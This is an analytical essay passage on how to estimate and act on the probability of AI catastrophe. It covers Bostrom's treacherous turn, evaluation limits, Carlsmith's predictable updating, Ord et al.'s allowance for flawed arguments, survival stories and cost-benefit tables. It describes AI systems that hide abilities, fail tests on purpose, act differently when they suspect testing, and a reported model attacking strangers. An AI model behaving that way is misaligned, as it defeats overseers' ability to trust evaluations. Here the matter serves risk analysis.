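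Distrusting what we observe undermines everyday judgements in both cases. A sceptical theist who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree seems unable to say whether helping would be right, since the child's suffering might serve some greater good. Bostrom thinks an AI could also hide its abilities by failing tests on purpose. Danaher points out that, for all anyone knew in 2015, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already have been biding its time. Engineers would then have to give up conclusions about AI that they draw from experience every day. This doubt is limited to AI, whereas critics think the theist's version affects beliefs about nearly everything.

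Danaher offers two opposite ways to respond. If these suspicions are absurd, Bostrom should drop or revise the treacherous turn, and careful testing regains its value. If they aren't, people should worry more than Bostrom does, and probably stop developing AI altogether. He sees one reason to favour the second response, which is that testers see an AI only in a few artificial settings, whereas everything in the world would be evidence about the intentions of a God who made it.

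Good behaviour gives some reassurance that an AI is safe, but the limit depends on how many dangerous AIs would hide the danger. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and half of all dangerous AIs would hide it perfectly. The other half would pass any given test only 10% of the time. Once the AI passes one test, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 50% to about 35%. Further passes bring it closer to 33%, but never below that, because they can't rule out an AI that hides perfectly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and confirmed no cases of sabotage. That result is evidence only against the kinds of danger that the tests would have revealed.

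The 2026 evidence bears on that limit in two ways. Mythos 5 attacked strangers while a testing institute was watching, which a patient deceiver would have avoided, so there is less reason to suspect that every current system is hiding something. But when Danaher wrote, it was only a possibility that an AI might recognise a test and behave better because of it. Now researchers can read models' reasoning and find them considering whether they are being tested. In the terms of Vavova's principle, there is now specific evidence that test results may mislead, not only a general possibility.

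Noticing a test doesn't show that the newer models have hidden aims, since a model with good aims could notice one too. But researchers can look for hidden aims by comparing how models act when they do and don't suspect a test. Researchers also can't assume that a model will treat real work as real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. For this reason, they advise testers to take misbehaviour seriously even when the model thinks the situation isn't real.

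Believers in catastrophe who treat an attack like the one in July as a sign of danger also have to treat the absence of such attacks as at least some sign of safety. On the earlier figures, an incident had a 90% probability if catastrophe was likely and 60% if it wasn't, so years of testing without one would have had probabilities of 10% and 40%. That would have favoured safety by 4 to 1, while the incident favoured danger by only 3 to 2.

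### Predictable updating

Anyone waiting for observations can also consider now what they expect to see. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith asks how worried people will be when they can see very advanced AI up close, and argues that their worry now should match. A rational person's present credence should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by likelihood, so if they already know which way new evidence will move them, they have no reason to wait for it.

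Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2%, but says they would go to 50% if a certain kind of AI disaster happened, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will. Their credence should already be at least 5%, even if they would fall to zero without the disaster. If 2% is the right credence for them, they can have at most a 4% chance of ever reaching 50%. The same arithmetic applies to Scott Alexander's forecast of a 50% chance of a frightening "warning shot". A reader who accepts that forecast, and expects to be at 20% after a warning shot, should be at 10% or more today.

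Carlsmith thinks people break this rule partly because they can accept an idea in theory long before they take it seriously. He had thought about AI risk for years and had expected AI to improve, but newer language models still made the risk feel more real to him.

Expecting to *feel* more worried isn't always a reason to raise an estimate, though. The rule is about the credence a person expects to have after responding well to the evidence, so they shouldn't raise their estimate now because they expect to be swept up in a panic, or lower it because they expect to get used to AI. It can also be consistent to expect more worry *if* advanced AI arrives. A reader who gives its arrival a 20% chance, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does arrive, has an overall estimate of 2%. That estimate should rise to 10% if they see advanced AI arrive and fall to zero if it never does. But a reader who is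 already sure it will arrive should be at 10% now.

Readers can check whether past events changed their estimates as much as they would have predicted. Someone who would have said in 2021 that an AI attacking strangers unprompted would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 20%, but who is still at 2%, may have a good explanation. They might not have imagined that testers would switch off the safeguards, or that the model would be trying to solve a puzzle it had been set. Otherwise, they have either found that such an attack is weaker evidence than they thought or become used to the news. The same check applies to reassuring results. A reader who already expects next year's models to do even better on the sandbox test should barely lower their estimate when they do.

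## What probability remains after the doubt, and how to act on it

A reader who distrusts the case for AI catastrophe still has to give catastrophe some probability. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so doubting the argument only returns the reader to the probability they would assign without it. People who agree about how far to trust the argument often disagree about that probability.

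### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to combine an argument with the chance that it is wrong. They were writing about particle accelerators. Physicists were about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, and safety reports had found practically no risk that it would destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues pointed out that such a report gives the probability of disaster only *if its argument is sound*. Since a catastrophe must happen either with the argument sound or with it unsound, its total probability is a sum:

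P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and sound) + P(catastrophe and unsound)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each part gives:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe given unsound) × P(unsound)

A report might put the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The assumed error rate isn't harsh, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. An earlier American collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed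 a gap in its safety analysis.

A reader might put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if the argument were sound and at 2% without it. If they give the argument a 20% chance of being sound, the same formula gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8, or 11.6%.

| Trust in the argument | Fallback of 0.01% | Fallback of 2% | Fallback of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10.4% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 12% |
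| 20% | 10% | 11.6% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 26% | 30% |

At 20% trust, the argument alone contributes ten percentage points, so cutting the fallback probability from 2% to 0.01% barely lowers the answer. At 1% trust, the answer depends mostly on the fallback probability.

Ord and colleagues recommend judging how far to trust an argument by asking separately whether its background theory is adequate, whether it applies that theory adequately to the case, and whether its calculations are right. In Carlsmith's report, the theory would be that capable planners tend to seek power, the application would be his six premises with their probabilities, and the calculation is trivial. A reader who gave the theory a 50% chance of being adequate, and the application a 40% chance if the theory is, would put the chance that the argument is sound at 20%.

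But a reader who really started at 2% can't simply choose 20% trust. Before reading, they can't have thought it more than 4% likely that a sound case for 50% existed, because half of 4% is already 2%. Going from 4% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. The quiz experiments suggest that being convinced has a ratio of 1.1 to 2.4, and even 2.4 would raise their trust only to about 9% and their estimate to about 4.5%. So 20% trust makes sense for someone who has independently checked some of the premises, or who has decided that 2% was too low to begin with.

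The formula changes extreme estimates most. Suppose a reader is 95% confident in an argument that the chance of AI catastrophe is one in a million, and would fall back on 2% if the argument were unsound. Their estimate should be about 0.1%, a thousand times the argued figure. The formula also lowers estimates close to 100%. If a reader accepts a case for a 99.5% chance of catastrophe but allows a 10% chance that the case is unsound, with the same 2% fallback, their estimate of humanity's chance of survival should rise from 0.5% to about 10%.

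Physicists disliked the reasoning. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, a CERN scientist named Mangano objected that anyone could assume the same one in a thousand chance of error about anything. Ord replied that the analysis should cover only experiments that could threaten humanity's existence. The paper gives a better answer, using the example of someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but with no plausible way for it to happen, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. A flaw in a safety argument is therefore alarming only if there is some reason to expect danger without the argument. This makes the fallback the most important term in such cases, though Ord and colleagues admit that it is also the hardest to estimate.

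### What to fall back on

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many claims about humanity's long-term future start out implausible, including the claim that AI poses a significant existential risk in the near term. In his view, nobody has offered enough evidence to overcome that implausibility. He complains that defenders often respond by assigning such a claim a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, and showing that 1% is enough for their conclusion, without arguing for the 1% itself.

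For comparison, Thorstad imagines a future "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Anyone can invent rival claims like this, and since they can't all be true, most must have tiny probabilities. One per cent is therefore not a cautious default for a strong claim about the future.

Thorstad was replying partly to another philosopher, Richard Yetter Chappell. Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) argues that a 99% chance that little is at stake doesn't make the *expected* stakes low. If the remaining 1% involves a big enough loss, and nothing equally large offsets it, that 1% largely determines the expected stakes. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger therefore has to show that it is vanishingly unlikely, not just that it is probably not real. Chappell thinks Thorstad made this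 mistake when he rejected the "time of perils" hypothesis as probably false. On that hypothesis, the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low.

The two arguments are compatible because Chappell explains what follows from a 1% chance, while Thorstad asks why anyone should accept that probability. Chappell also allows people to give a claim an extremely small probability if they sincerely think it deserves one.

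Neither settles the fallback for AI, but some of Thorstad's comparisons are too harsh for it. A time of carols is absurdly specific and nobody expects it, whereas an AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and thousands of AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% or more. A reader also doesn't have to believe that humanity will be safe for a million years afterwards, which is one of the claims Thorstad finds least plausible. So 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is far too low, but that doesn't establish 2%. Some researchers presumably gave high estimates because they had heard the argument that the reader is now assuming to be unsound, so their opinions should count for less. The fallback should rest on the remaining evidence, such as the speed of AI progress, the observed misbehaviour of AI systems and humanity's record with other dangerous technologies.

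### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the frequency of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

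A forecaster's record can't validate such judgements, because someone could have an excellent record on elections and wars and still greatly overstate the risk of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. This forecaster would put a one in a million risk at 1%, overstating it ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better under a common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another rule.

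This is a strong case against treating 2% or 11.6% as a measurement. But as critics of the essay point out, an unknown risk isn't necessarily low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also list several reasons forecasters might exaggerate the risk, but omit reasons they might understate it. They defend this by saying that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof, but that principle is about who must justify a policy and isn't evidence that the risk is small.

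*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Like people who warn about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to support them. Decisions about risk commonly depend on imprecise and disputed expert judgement, and when a decision can't wait, doing nothing is an option that needs justifying like any other.

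### Steps to disaster and ways to survive

The same person can also give very different estimates depending on how they divide up the question. Soares objects that multiplying the probabilities of several premises, as Carlsmith did to reach about 5%, biases the estimate downwards because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. If each of six steps had a 95% probability, the total would be 74%, but someone who cautiously put each at 80% would get 26%. A single chain of premises also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using obedient AI to seize power.

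Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and list the ways in which humanity might survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any systems that do have destructive goals.

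Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If every safeguard has the same chance of working, the results are:

| Chance that each safeguard works | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 62% | 2% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 44% | 10% |
| 10% | 66% |

To put the risk at 0.01%, a sceptic must be 90% confident in each of the four safeguards that Cappelen and colleagues consider, even though the figure may look like ordinary scepticism about a speculative story. They think each safeguard faces serious difficulties. A ban, for example, would need the agreement of rivals who each gain by continuing to develop AI. They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%, and that sceptics owe an explanation of how humanity will survive.

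Their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because he stopped at 2070 and they consider the next few thousand years, over which a scientific barrier or a ban is much less likely to last. They also don't count a loss of political control that leaves people free in their private lives, which would be a catastrophe under the definition used for the reader's 2%.

Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* (2025), suggests estimating the risk both by listing routes to disaster and by listing ways to survive, because the two methods tend to err in opposite directions. Missing some routes to disaster makes the first estimate too low, and missing some ways to survive makes the second too high. His example of a missed way to survive is a world with many powerful AI systems, none of them loyal to humans, that keep each other in check. If the first estimate came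 out higher than the second, at least one of them would have to be wrong.

In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound, and are willing to add Dung's example as a fifth survival story. But they doubt that they have missed much. Someone wondering whether a friend will come to a party, they argue, can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason. The analogy somewhat favours their case, since people have years of experience with parties but not with threats from AI. The upper bound also holds only if the individual probabilities are right. A person who hesitates to say that a safeguard will almost certainly fail makes the same kind of error that Soares criticises, and their estimate of the risk will also be too low.

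Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds*, shows how unstable the 6.25% is. If people use aligned AI to watch over other AI, a failure of alignment also removes some of their means of oversight. Grossi supposes that half of the ways of achieving oversight depend on alignment. Oversight, the last safeguard, then has a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, which raises the total to 9.4%. If some ways also depend on a successful ban, the total rises to 10.4%. But an unknown safeguard with a 50% chance of working would lower the original figure to 3.1%, and four such safeguards would lower it to 0.39%. Since nobody can say how many unknown safeguards there are, Grossi doubts that any number or range is justified.

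The increase to 10.4% is less convincing than the fall. Cappelen and colleagues had already defined oversight's 50% as its chance of working after the other safeguards fail, so anyone who considered the connection between safeguards when choosing that number wouldn't need to correct for it again. The unknown safeguards and unknown routes to disaster are harder to account for, and they leave the reader with a range at best.

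### Which decisions depend on the number

A rough range can be enough for some decisions. On a simple cost-benefit view, a measure is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe times the share of that risk the measure removes exceeds the measure's cost, expressed as a fraction of what a catastrophe would destroy. The figures below are invented, and the last column is the cost divided by the share of the risk removed.

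| Measure | Share of the risk removed | Cost, as a share of the loss in a catastrophe | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and monitoring | 2% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Compulsory safety tests | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| A long worldwide halt | 50% | 10% | 20% |

At a 50% probability of catastrophe, all three measures are worthwhile. At 10%, the tests and the research are still worthwhile, but the halt is not. At 2%, only the research is. A reader whose doubts bring them down from 50% to 10% should therefore change their mind only about the halt. If they put 20% trust in the argument, the same measures are worthwhile whether their fallback estimate is 0.01%, 2% or 10%, because the resulting estimates all lie between 10% and 18%. At 1% trust, the fallback matters, because the tests are worthwhile only if it is 10%.

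People who agree on the probability can still disagree about the rest of the table. If the harm from a halt were 4% of the loss instead of 10%, a halt would be worth taking at any probability above 8%. If a halt increased the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on development, no probability would justify it. In Grossi's account of how that could happen, a frightening accident leads to an attempted ban, research loses its funding, and a powerful system arrives anyway when the methods for controlling it are out of date.

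The total probability also doesn't show which measures would help. Two people could both put it at 10% and have reason to favor different measures. Cappelen and colleagues note that a person who puts most hope in oversight should want tools for detecting and disabling dangerous systems. Someone who puts more hope in a ban should prepare to use the next serious accident to win support for one.

Personal choices work similarly. Suppose someone is deciding whether to leave their job for AI safety research, and their estimate of the probability of catastrophe falls from 50% to 10%. The research becomes roughly a fifth as valuable, if the chance that their work prevents a catastrophe falls in proportion. Staying makes sense only if their current job is worth more than that.

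### Where caution becomes Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in AI safety. If extinction means losing everyone who might ever be born, almost any chance of it seems to make preventing it everyone's top priority.

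One objection is that the case for acting on AI risk depends on multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. At 10%, the case doesn't need that reasoning. Even at 0.1%, a disaster that would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive means eight million expected deaths, without counting future generations. A useful test of a measure is whether it would still be worthwhile if only people now alive counted. If its value depends on multiplying a one in a trillion chance by trillions of trillions of future lives, the answer comes almost entirely from two guesses.

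Another problem with tiny probabilities is that they appear on both sides of a decision. Halting AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also prevent the development of technology that would have stopped a future plague. If both chances are around one in a trillion, nobody can tell which is larger, and the case for halting AI is no better than the case against dropping a pencil because it might somehow cause a disaster. People can compare the two chances if one is 10% and the other is much smaller.

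A reader can also end up making the wager because the chance that their own action matters is tiny. Catastrophe may have a 10% probability while a particular donation has only a one in a trillion chance of averting it. With eight billion lives at stake, that donation saves 0.008 lives in expectation, which may or may not be better than giving the money to a hospital, even though the probability of catastrophe is high.

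### Why drastic measures need more confidence

In the table, a halt needs a higher probability mainly because it sacrifices more. The reader's uncertainty is a further reason to start with research. Their 11.6% combines a 20% chance that the argument is sound and the right probability is 50% with an 80% chance that the right probability is 2%. Halting now would sacrifice 10% of what a catastrophe would destroy and save an expected 5.8%. If the reader could first find out whether the argument was sound, they would halt only if it was, sacrificing 10% to save an expected 25%. They have a one in five chance of that 15% gain, so finding out is worth up to 3% of what a catastrophe would destroy. Someone certain that 11.6% was right would gain nothing from the same research.

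This assumes that the answer comes while a halt is still possible. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each year of development builds AI further into society and makes it harder to give up. If research will probably finish too late, the reader has more reason to support a temporary pause, or at least to prepare for one.

Some people would replace cost-benefit analysis with the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), doubts that this would help much, because the answer depends on how many choices a regulator considers together. If each of 100 new systems has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator who looks at one at a time could approve them all, although together they carry a risk of about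 9.5%. A regulator who considers the whole series might ban it, and the principle doesn't specify which regulator is right. Cappelen and colleagues reply that, ideally, a decision to develop AI this year should also count the later development it makes more likely, and that at some point the principle would then require a ban. They concede that it would be hard to know when, and that a ban in Europe alone would achieve little while the United States and China continued.

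Governments also have to justify drastic measures to the people those measures burden. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting the open release of AI models, which would impose a sacrifice on companies and users because of a speculative danger. They don't object to private decision-makers using forecasts. A reader can change careers because of an 11.6% estimate that nobody else accepts, but a government that banned a technology because of the same estimate would have to explain where the 20% and the 2% came from. It would have much less to explain if it paid for monitoring, or required companies to report when their systems attacked outsiders, since those measures would be useful even to people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely.
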